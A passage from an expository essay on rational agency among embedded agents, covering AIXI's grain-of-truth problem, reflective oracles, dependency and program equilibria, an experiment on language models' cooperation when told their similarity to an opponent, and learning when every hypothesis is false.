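where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

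AIXI's set of possible environments contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by producing lower bounds that rise towards the true value but don't show how close they are. AIXI's own predictions, the weighted average over all these environments, belong to the set because they can be approximated in the same way, but its choices do not. To choose between two acts, AIXI has to compare their values, and a program with only a rising lower bound for each can never establish which value is higher, because the lower bound now behind may still overtake the other. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the set, so two AIXIs playing each other have no grain of truth.

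*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct repair, called joint AIXI. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if one program had generated both, and then conditions on its own actions. But its policy is still outside its set of hypotheses, so the usual learning guarantees do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analyze the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

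Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment. Suppose that each observation copies the action before it. For at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this pattern, and its probability for the correct observation repeatedly falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. Ordinary AIXI learns the pattern whatever the actions are. Joint AIXI can fail because it also weights each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the agent's actions, so a hypothesis that is right about the environment can lose weight if it predicts those actions badly.

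Some programs stop or run forever without producing another symbol, so the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Normalising the prior divides each probability by their sum, so 0.6 and 0.1 become about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

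Nobody knows whether the original version fails in practice. The harmful sequences are not computable, so no ordinary program would produce them. Joint AIXI is not computable either, so it might choose such a sequence, but it also might never do so.

### An oracle for questions about its own users

Fallenstein and colleagues take a different approach. They give every agent access to a device called a reflective oracle. An agent can submit a program *M* and a probability *p*, which amounts to the question "Is the probability that *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" *M* may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle must obey these rules:

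- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any fixed odds.

The oracle may answer randomly when the probability it is asked about is exactly ½, and this prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer should have been no. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer should have been yes. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so a random answer is allowed.

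One still has to show that a single oracle can obey the rules for every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues do this with a fixed-point argument:

1. Write down a list that gives, for every question, the probability that the oracle says yes, and for every program, the probability that it outputs 1.
2. Revise the answers on the list. Change each one to a certain yes or a certain no wherever the program's listed probability requires it, and allow any answer at the boundary.
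3. Revise the programs' probabilities. Take one step of each program's computation, and use the listed probabilities for the oracle's answer and for the rest of the program's run.
4. A list that can survive this revision unchanged describes an oracle that obeys the rules.

A generalisation of the fixed-point theorem used in Nash's proof guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem applies only because any answer is allowed at the boundary. If only yes-or-no answers were allowed, the liar program would have no consistent entry.

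An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than ½. If act 1 means taking a $10 bill worth 1 and act 0 means taking a $5 bill worth 0.5, the probability is 0.75, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes the $10. It never has to simulate anyone, so there is no infinite loop even if the outcome depends on other agents that use the same method.

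The agent needs a program that gives the outcome of each act. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it has one, built according to causal decision theory, so their oracle solves the problem of mutual prediction but not that of counterfactuals.

In matching pennies, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. Heads is better for the first player if *y* is above ½, and better for the second if *x* is below ½. If *y* were above ½, the oracle would have to tell the first player to show heads, so *x* would be 1. It would then have to tell the second to show tails, so *y* would be 0, which contradicts the assumption. The other cases where *x* or *y* differs from ½ fail in the same way, so only *x* = *y* = ½ is consistent, and the players randomise because the oracle randomises its answers.

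Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in general. The agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions follow its rules. The description of the world does not have to list the players, since each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. In the earlier game where two players gain by both choosing A or both choosing B, some oracles lead them to A and others to B. The agents do not work out which equilibrium to play, because their shared oracle determines it.

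### A set of policies that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used these oracles to address the grain of truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues later corrected and extended their work. They consider the set of all policies that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can carry out, which includes every computable policy. The set also contains a mixed policy that represents complete uncertainty over the set, and a best response for any player with those beliefs. The players' beliefs therefore cover the best responses that other such players choose. In a repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players with these beliefs meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions and eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium.

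This does not contradict Nachbar, because the set violates purity. If all the programs are numbered, a policy can ask the oracle in round *t* what program *t* would do and then do the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the set has a number, and in the round with that number it takes an action that the contrary policy avoids. Therefore, no deterministic policy in the set can take only actions that the contrary policy might take.

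The reply to Foster and Young is less satisfying. Wyeth and colleagues point out that their set is countable, so it cannot include payoffs disturbed by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value by influencing the players' beliefs. It can do this because some programs never produce an output, and the oracle assigns the missing probability. But a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never computable, so nearly all of the disturbed games fall outside their theorem. They have found a large class of games in which rational learning works, and Foster and Young's result still holds outside it.

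All of these constructions assume unlimited computation, but Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can give provisional answers that converge to the right ones. Their program goes through the possible questions in order. At stage *k*, it chooses rough answers to the first *k* questions, runs the programs involved for *k* steps, and checks for violations of the rules. If it finds that it can't extend its earlier answers, it goes back and changes them. Each answer eventually stops changing, but there is no signal when this has happened. No result this strong is known for AIXI itself, and Wyeth and Hutter think it could lead to practical approximations. They also call the need for unbounded computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would approach improving itself.

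The agents must also share one oracle, which makes their beliefs about each other mutually consistent. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### A predictor that includes itself

Wyeth and colleagues mostly consider agents that keep their beliefs about the environment separate from any beliefs about themselves. Meulemans and colleagues need a grain of truth for agents with coupled beliefs, whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe. They extend reflective oracles to these agents and also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

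The inductor is a weighted average of the predictions of many programs, as in Solomonoff's theory, but these programs can consult an oracle about the inductor itself. They can query whether the inductor's probability that the next bit is 1 (or 0) after a given history is greater than *p*. The inductor's predictions therefore depend on the programs' outputs, which depend on the oracle's answers about the inductor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists, again allowing the oracle to answer randomly when the probability is exactly *p*, but they do not know whether there is only one. The inductor's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any universe in its class, including those with agents that use the inductor to make their own predictions.

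The inductor's main advantage is that it leaves out programs that never produce an output, which is closer to Solomonoff's original idea. A reflective oracle may assign these programs' missing probability to 0 or 1 in any way, so they add arbitrary predictions to the average. Meulemans and colleagues concede that the advantage makes little difference in computable universes, where agents with a reflective oracle learn to predict accurately anyway.

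The inductor has two drawbacks. All agents that use it must have the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. Each program can also consult the oracle only a limited number of times per bit of output, which rules out planning over an infinite future. The agents instead plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use the inductor's predictions of their own behavior for the steps beyond that.

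Planning only one step ahead may be less restrictive than it sounds. Once an agent has learned to predict that it will always plan one step ahead, planning one step on top of that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. But the known proof that such an agent approaches full planning needs a condition that Meulemans and colleagues show is false for Solomonoff-style priors. The condition is unnecessary if the agent plans further ahead as time goes on.

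### Beliefs about what nobody tries

A grain of truth ensures that an agent learns to predict what will happen if it behaves as it does, but not that it learns what would happen if it behaved differently. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or even that there is another player. The first shows heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three, and the second wins the other. Either could win every round, the first by always showing heads and the second by showing tails, tails, heads.

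Neither player will try a different move if each thinks it too likely to bring lasting losses. Suppose the second player gives probability 0.3 to the truth and 0.7 to a hypothesis that is identical until she shows tails, after which she always loses. Showing tails is then worth at most 0.3 a round to her, less than the ⅓ she already gets. As long as she shows heads, both hypotheses make the same correct predictions, so nothing she sees changes their probabilities. Her prior contains a grain of truth and she updates it perfectly, but she goes on losing two rounds in three. The first player has more to lose, so a probability of 0.4 for a similar hypothesis is enough to stop him.

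This could not happen to Kalai and Lehrer's players because they know the payoffs. A player who knows that she is playing matching pennies can win half of the rounds on average by tossing a fair coin, whatever the other player does, so no belief about the other player could make winning only a third look optimal to her. When players don't know the game, accurate predictions place almost no limit on how they behave. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policies in any environment, each agent can have beliefs that make its own policy look optimal and that its experience never contradicts. Some of these beliefs are bizarre, and a reasonable prior might give them little weight. But the Solomonoff prior does not always do so, because its weights depend on the programming language used to measure the length of each hypothesis, and some languages make bizarre hypotheses short.

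An agent with the trader's absurd bets about the $10 bill was in the same position, and the remedy is again some form of exploration. Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. The second player would pick the true hypothesis 30% of the time, show tails, and discover that nothing terrible happens. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1, even if they don't know at the start what the game is or that other players exist. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting the method to agents with coupled beliefs, but nobody has yet done so.

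Like other kinds of exploration, this is dangerous when the fear is justified, because the second player would eventually show tails anyway. She would still be playing well by the theorem's standard, which is the best she can do from that point on, because by then every policy is equally bad.

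## Games in which the players' choices are not independent

Kalai and Lehrer's learners approach a Nash equilibrium partly because each treats the other's policy as independent of her own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Some theorists have therefore dropped the assumption of independence and defined equilibria in which one player's choice can be connected with another's. Nearly all of these definitions allow mutual cooperation, but they differ on what the connection is.

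### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed the simplest version in 1983. It applies to symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs. A superrational player assumes that the other player is as rational as she is and faces the same problem, so both will reach the same answer. In the prisoner's dilemma this leaves only two outcomes, 2 each or 1 each, so she cooperates.

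In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) accepts the conclusion of superrationality, an older argument of this kind, but thinks the argument skips steps. If defection is the rational choice, as the standard theory holds, then equally rational players will both defect. Similarity leads to cooperation only if a player also believes that the other would choose differently if she did, and that this should count in her decision. Superrationality assumes both without a theory of choice to support them. It also does not apply when the players' positions differ.

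### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's own proposal is meant to supply that theory. He doubted that the idea made sense, so he put it aside for two decades and first published it in 2003.

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution *P* over the players' choices. It represents what the players believe about each other, and these beliefs may link one player's choice to another's. A player values an act *a* by the payoff she expects given that she performs it:

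$$V(a)=\sum_{b}u(a,b)\,P(b\mid a)$$

where *b* ranges over the other player's acts. *P* is a dependency equilibrium if, for every player, each act with positive probability has a value at least as high as that of any other act.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let *p* and *q* again be the probabilities that the other player cooperates if you cooperate and if you defect, so that cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 1 + 2*q*. If both acts have positive probability, neither can be better than the other, so 2*p* = 1 + 2*q*, or

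$$p-q=\tfrac12$$

A player would have no reason ever to defect if the difference were larger, and no reason ever to cooperate if it were smaller.

Suppose each player cooperates with probability *x* overall. Then *xp* + (1 − *x*)*q* must equal *x*, and since *p* is *q* + ½, *q* must be *x*/2 and *p* must be (1 + *x*)/2. This gives one equilibrium for each value of *x* between 0 and 1:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
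|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Defect | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Each player's expected payoff is 1 + *x*. If *x* is ½, the players make the same choice three times in four and expect 1.5 each, compared with 1 from mutual defection.

Some dependency equilibria also favor one player. Suppose that both players cooperate with probability ⅓, both defect with probability ⅓, and the row player alone defects with probability ⅓. Whichever act they choose, the row player expects 2 and the column player expects 1. No dependency equilibrium is more unequal than this, because none gives a player less than she can guarantee herself, which here is 1.

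### Mutual cooperation as a limit

When *x* is 1, nobody ever defects, so *q* is 0/0. The definition therefore cannot compare cooperating with defecting, for the same reason that an agent cannot condition on an act it is certain not to perform. Spohn's official definition avoids this problem by using sequences of distributions that give every combination of acts positive probability. A distribution counts as an equilibrium if such a sequence converges to it and the values of the acts satisfy the condition in the limit.

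We can approach mutual cooperation by giving each of the three other outcomes a small probability ε and letting ε shrink to zero. A player who cooperates becomes almost certain that the other does too, so the value of cooperating approaches 2. A player who defects always has an even chance of meeting a cooperator, so defecting is also worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies.

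The definition requires only one sequence that works, and not every sequence does. If mutual defection had probability ε² instead of ε, a player who defected would almost certainly be defecting alone, and defecting would be worth 3 in the limit. Meeting the definition therefore shows that cooperation is rational if the players believe a defector would meet another defector at least half of the time, but not that they have any reason to believe this.

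In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give an equivalent definition that does not use limits. They take conditional probabilities as basic, so a player can assign a probability to the other player's cooperation given an act that she is sure she will not perform. This makes the probability explicit but still does not determine what it should be.

### Too many equilibria

Spohn and colleagues prove that if a combination of acts gives every player at least as much as some dependency equilibrium does, it is a dependency equilibrium too. They consider this good news because it means individually rational players can always reach an outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

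The definition also admits some very bad outcomes. In the game where two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ, suppose each player is certain that the other's choice will differ from her own, whichever act she chooses. Both acts are then worth 0 to each player, so neither act is better than the other and the players are in a dependency equilibrium.

Bargaining games also have too many dependency equilibria. Suppose one player proposes to split $4 either evenly or 3 to 1 in his own favor, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a table where both choose at once, the only Nash equilibrium is the unequal split. The even split is also a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks an unequal proposal would fail at least a third of the time, since he then expects no more than $2 from it. The theory therefore allows the roughly fair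 splits that people often propose in experiments, but it doesn't favor them, because every split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer can choose any split.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends dependency equilibria to players who are unsure of each other's goals and circumstances. Treutlein finds that in this setting too, any outcome that everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so he needs a separate theory of bargaining to determine which of these outcomes the players should aim for.

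In a game with two players and two acts each, the dependency equilibria that give every act positive probability usually form a curve, because a joint distribution has three free numbers and the equilibrium condition provides two equations. *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) studies these curves, which for typical games are elliptic curves, a kind of smooth cubic curve. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception. Its curve splits into two pieces, because the equations together imply that either the two outcomes in which only one player defects are equally probable, or mutual cooperation and mutual defection are. The paper also proves that every prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than mutual defection.

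The definition determines which endpoints of these curves count as equilibria. *Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) uses a looser notion of limit than Spohn's, under which an outcome in which only one player defects is also an equilibrium. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome because the cooperator would get 0.

The set of solutions to the dependency equations grows quickly with the number of players. A game with three players and two acts each typically has finitely many Nash equilibria, but its set of solutions to these equations is four-dimensional. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a compromise in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on one another. This reduces the number of equilibria but requires knowing the graph.

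### How correlated equilibria differ

Game theory already had an equilibrium for connected choices, Aumann's correlated equilibrium of 1974. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of acts from a known distribution and tells each player only her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. For every act *a* that the mediator might recommend and every alternative *a′*,

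$$\sum_b u(a,b)\,P(b\mid a)\;\ge\;\sum_b u(a',b)\,P(b\mid a)$$

In a dependency equilibrium, the last term is P(b | a′) instead. The player revises her beliefs to fit the act she is considering, whereas a player who considers disobeying the mediator keeps the beliefs she formed from the recommendation.

This small change in the formula reverses the result in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the mediator tells you to cooperate, and you infer that the other player will cooperate with probability *r*. Obeying is worth 2*r* and disobeying is worth 1 + 2*r*, so you disobey. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

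A mediator does help in other games. In one of Aumann's examples, two players get 6 each if both are gentle and nothing if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 7 and the gentle one gets 2. If both must do equally well, the most each can expect is about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (Connelly, Galgano and colleagues, 2025) explains that they satisfy linear inequalities and form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is therefore another correlated equilibrium, which is not always true of dependency equilibria.

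### Visible intentions and visible programs

The choices of Halpern and Pass's translucent players are connected by ordinary causation, since one player's change of mind may leak to the others. Each player has beliefs about what the others would do if she switched strategies. A combination of strategies is a translucent equilibrium if the players could know that they are playing it while it is common knowledge that each player expects the others to stay rational even if she switches.

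Halpern and Pass characterise these equilibria in terms of payoffs alone. The players' strategies must survive the repeated deletion of any strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another. Each player must also get at least as much as she could guarantee herself among the strategies that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff from cooperating is 2 and the worst from defecting is 1, so cooperation survives. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, more than the 1 she could guarantee herself, so it is a translucent equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a translucent equilibrium.

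As with dependency equilibria, the definition requires only that suitable beliefs exist. For mutual cooperation, each player must think that a plan to defect has at least an even chance of leaking and causing the other player to defect too. Strangers in separate cells have no reason to believe this.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz made the players fully transparent by having each submit a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge give the standard example, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and she gets at most 1. The pair of identical programs is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz proved that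 program equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold her to.

The example is fragile, because adding a blank line to one program makes both of them defect. A program can avoid this by cooperating if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources implies that two such programs do cooperate, even if their code differs. A more basic objection is that the players are no longer in the original dilemma. They can commit in advance and inspect each other's commitments, and nobody disputes that this makes cooperation rational.

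### Perfect prediction between players who take turns

In *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, Fourny (2018) argues for a "non-Nashian" game theory, developed from an idea of the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. For simultaneous games, he points to superrationality, under which both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. His own contribution with Dupuy concerns games where players take turns and see each other's moves.

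Fourny's example is a baker, Peter, who can hand Mary a loaf before she pays. Once she has the bread, not paying is worth 2 to her and paying is worth 1. In the standard analysis she will not pay, so Peter keeps the loaf. In Fourny's perfect prediction equilibrium, Mary assumes that Peter has correctly foreseen her decision. He would not have given her the bread if she were not going to pay, so she regards not paying as inconsistent with having the bread, and she pays. In general, a player excludes any move that, if foreseen, would have led an earlier player to do something else, and then picks the best remaining move.

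Fourny says that Mary is maximising her own payoff here, though critics often mistake this for kindness. He compares the independence of choices to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which one can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. The resulting equilibrium is always Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

That is a weak guarantee, as a prisoner's dilemma with turns shows. Suppose the first player moves openly and the second then responds:

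1. If the second player were going to defect after cooperation, the first would get 0. Foreseeing this, he would have defected, which gives him at least 1. So the second player cannot defect after cooperation.
2. If the second player were going to defect after defection, the first would get 1. Foreseeing this, he would have cooperated and got 2. So the second player cannot defect after defection either.
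3. The second player therefore cooperates whatever the first does, and the first defects.

The first player gets 3 and the second gets 0. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, but the second player could have had 1 by defecting. She doesn't defect because she reasons that if she did, the first player's move, which she has already seen, would not have happened. Mary's reasoning is the same, and it seems more sensible only because it leads to a fair exchange.

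### Equilibria of embedded learners

Meulemans and colleagues define equilibria for agents that learn, combining Spohn's idea with the work of Kalai and Lehrer. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs about the universe it is in, including beliefs about how its behavior is connected with that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the true similarities between the agents replace these beliefs. Two exact copies that play the prisoner's dilemma once cooperate in an embedded equilibrium because their choices match.

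Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with coupled beliefs converge to subjective embedded equilibria. For any ε above zero, the agents eventually play so that none expects to gain more than ε by changing its policy. The result holds if each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses a best response to them, treating its own acts as evidence. Each agent's prior must also contain a grain of truth, which here means some weight on the actual universe with all the agents in it.

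One of their examples shows how learning can lead to cooperation. Two identical learners play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy and always doing the same as it does, and probability 1 − α to their two policies being independent draws from the same collection. Suppose for simplicity that each considers only the current round, and that both have defected so far. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy drawn from this collection would have defected throughout.

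If the learners are copies, one draw explains both records, so the evidence has probability *m*. If they are independent, both draws had to be defectors, so it has probability *m*². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other is a copy is now

$$w=\frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m+(1-\alpha)m^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m}$$

The difference *p* − *q* is 1 for a copy and 0 for an independent player, so for a learner that is unsure it is *w*. The learner cooperates when *w* is above ½, that is, when

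$$m<\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.25. Suppose a random policy cooperates with some fixed probability, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Then *m* is 1/(*t* + 1) after *t* rounds of defection, which is exactly 0.25 after three rounds and 0.2 after four. The learners cooperate in the fifth round and from then on, because every further match makes it more likely that they are copies. (The learners' own policy is missing from this prior. Giving it a weight of 1% supplies the grain of truth and settles the tie in the fourth round in favor of defecting.)

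This good outcome depends on the prior. If a random policy has a 30% chance of being "always defect", *m* never falls below 0.3, and the learners defect forever. Neither becomes more than about 45% sure that the other is its copy, because two unrelated defectors would have produced the same record. Their prior has a grain of truth and they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, although they are copies and would do better to cooperate.

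The theorem guarantees convergence only to a subjective equilibrium. By itself, it rules out very little behavior, because suitable beliefs can make any deterministic policy look optimal without ever conflicting with experience. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends mostly on their initial beliefs about acts they never try.

### Telling language models how similar they are

Some artificial agents share a design, and researchers have begun to test how they respond to information about it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that its similarity to the other player was a given percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and collected ten decisions at each level. The percentages in this first experiment were not based on any measurement.

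When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

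Kundu and colleagues also used a model to classify the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing. Maximising one's own payoff was important in all conditions, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tended to follow causal decision theory, concluding that it should defect because it could not affect the other player.

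Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to describe this behavior. Let *b* be the probability that the other player would make the same switch as you. If both of you are cooperating and you switch to defection, you expect 3 − 2*b*, by the same arithmetic as for a leak, so switching leaves you worse off if *b* is above ½. When *b* is 0, this is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, the players must choose the best outcome on the diagonal. Kundu and colleagues offer this as a model of what language models do, and grant that a causal theorist would defect whatever *b* is.

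The models' written reasoning may explain why they switched between 60% and 80%. Most models that did a calculation treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperation then has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50%, and the next score tested was 60%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice to theirs. In that case *p* − *q* is twice the score minus 1, so cooperation has the higher expected payoff only when the score is above 75%, and the next score tested was 80%.

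More worryingly, the source of the score had little effect on the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of the models, telling each in separate runs that the score came from one of ten sources. These included agreement on moral questions and agreement between coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score was 100%.

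The researchers then computed real scores for these five models from 150 questions in each of four tests, and let the models play each other. In one condition the score was usually the rate at which two models' answers agreed. In the other, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself. Mutual defection pays 1 on average and mutual cooperation pays 2:

| Basis of the score | Measured agreement | The models' own judgement |
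|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Very hard exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row is the most informative. The models gave different answers to the exam questions, so their measured similarity scores were low, and they nearly always defected. But when they judged their similarity themselves, they rated it as high and often cooperated. None of these scores directly measures whether two models will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. A model that cooperated because of a high score would get 0 against GPT-5.4 mini, which ignored the score in the first experiment. The experiments show that a claim of similarity can lead models to cooperate, but not that models detect similarity and respond to it.

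### Whether the connection belongs in the game

Game theorists have a standard reply to all of these proposals. If something connects the players' choices, such as a leak, a mediator or an exchange of programs, it belongs in the description of the game, and one should look for Nash equilibria of that fuller game. Without such a connection, any remaining correlation is irrelevant to what a player should do. Spohn and colleagues explain this second point with a causal model, in which a player's choice is an intervention that cuts it off from whatever would otherwise have caused it. The choices then have no common cause, so a player has no reason to treat her own as evidence about the other's.

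The first part of the reply works well for several of the concepts above. Program equilibria are already Nash equilibria of a larger game. Correlated equilibria correspond to Nash equilibria of a game in which the players communicate first. One can represent a leak by adding a stage at which one player may see what the other is about to do and respond.

Adding the source of the dependence to the game works less well for Spohn's case. He argues that an agent's beliefs and desires cause her choice, and that two players' beliefs and desires can have causes in common. The prisoners may have come to think alike over years of committing crimes together, and may still think alike after the police separate them. Suppose we add this history to the game as an opening move by chance, which puts both players in the same frame of mind, either cooperative or uncooperative. If each can still choose freely,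 both defect, since defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 in either frame of mind, and the common cause makes no difference. If the frame of mind settles what they do, they have no choices left to analyse.

The dispute is therefore about whether a choice is an intervention. Treating it as one is a substantial assumption for an embedded agent, since its deliberation has causes like everything else, and a copy of the agent shares them. But even if a correlation is real, it does not follow that a player should rely on it. Spohn says that the players are free to break the connection between them, in which case they defect. If one player could break it while the other did not, she would get 3 instead of 2. Cooperation avoids this temptation only if her decision to break the connection would be evidence that the other player was breaking it too, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about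 whether to act on such evidence.

The reply is harder to defend when the players are copies. A defender might say that exact copies should cooperate because two of the four outcomes are impossible, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, however, that each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing the opposite of what it decides. All four outcomes are then possible, so the original table applies again and the advice changes to defection, even though cooperating copies would still average almost exactly 2 and defecting copies almost exactly 1. The defender can avoid this abrupt change by advising exact copies to defect as well. This is consistent, but it is causal decision theory applied to games, so it gives no independent reason to reject the other equilibria.

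## Choosing with a model smaller than the world

The results on learning in games require a grain of truth. The general form of this condition, called realizability, is that an agent gives positive probability to the way things are. An agent much smaller than its world will usually not meet it.

### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses, that it rains on 80% of days and that it rains on 20%, and starts with equal confidence in each. In fact, every day is like a fair coin toss. Each rainy day multiplies her odds in favor of the wet hypothesis by 4, and each dry day divides them by 4. After 100 days, the numbers of rainy and dry days will typically differ by about 10, so she will give odds of around a million to one (4¹⁰) in favor of one false hypothesis over the other. Sooner or later the balance will tip the other way and she will become just as sure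 of the other hypothesis, and she will keep switching between the two forever.

The earlier bound on prediction error still holds in a weaker form. Demski and Garrabrant compare Bayesian learning to dividing one's trust among experts. Each day's loss is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If her initial trust in an expert *h* is π(h), her total loss never exceeds that expert's by more than −log₂ π(h). Our forecaster is therefore never more than 1 bit behind the better of her two hypotheses, however long she continues. The bound helps little here because both hypotheses are bad. In the long run, each loses about 0.32 bits a day more than someone who always says 50%.

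Her other estimates have no such protection. She nearly always gives rain a probability near 80% or 20%, but it rains half the time in both cases, so her probabilities are badly calibrated. Her estimate of how often it rains never settles. Demski and Garrabrant add that estimates of hidden variables may also be bad and attempts to identify causal structure may fail.

Her choices are also worse. Suppose that every day she can take 7 for certain, or bet on rain or on dry weather and get 10 if she is right. Each bet is worth 5, but she usually values the one she favors at nearly 8. In the long run she bets almost every day and averages 5 instead of 7. The loss of AIXI's predictions relative to any computable predictor is similarly bounded, even if the world is not computable. But the known proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is in its class.

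### A finite agent in an infinite grid

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the agent smaller than its world by placing it inside that world, rather than by limiting its memory. Their environment is a process that can carry out any computation and follows the same local rule everywhere. An example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of the grid. Some of its cells hold inputs, some outputs and the rest its internal state, and the grid's rule carries out all of its computations.

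Predicting one cell a single step ahead requires knowing the states of 9 cells. Predicting it two steps ahead requires 25, and a hundred steps ahead requires 201², or 40,401. However large the agent is, predicting far enough ahead requires information about more cells than the agent contains. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent has a finite capacity and cannot produce some patterns of behavior. They also prove that, if the agent can observe everything that affects its internal state from outside, it is in the same position as an agent facing a partially observable decision process with infinitely many states.

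They then propose a goal for such agents, which they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that generates *x*, and let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest one that does so when given *y*. An agent's interactivity is

$$I=K(\text{future behavior})-K(\text{future behavior}\mid\text{past behavior})$$

An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its future is simple, and one that behaves randomly scores low because its past does not help predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable score grows with the agent's capacity, and that an agent pursuing a high score does worse if it stops learning.

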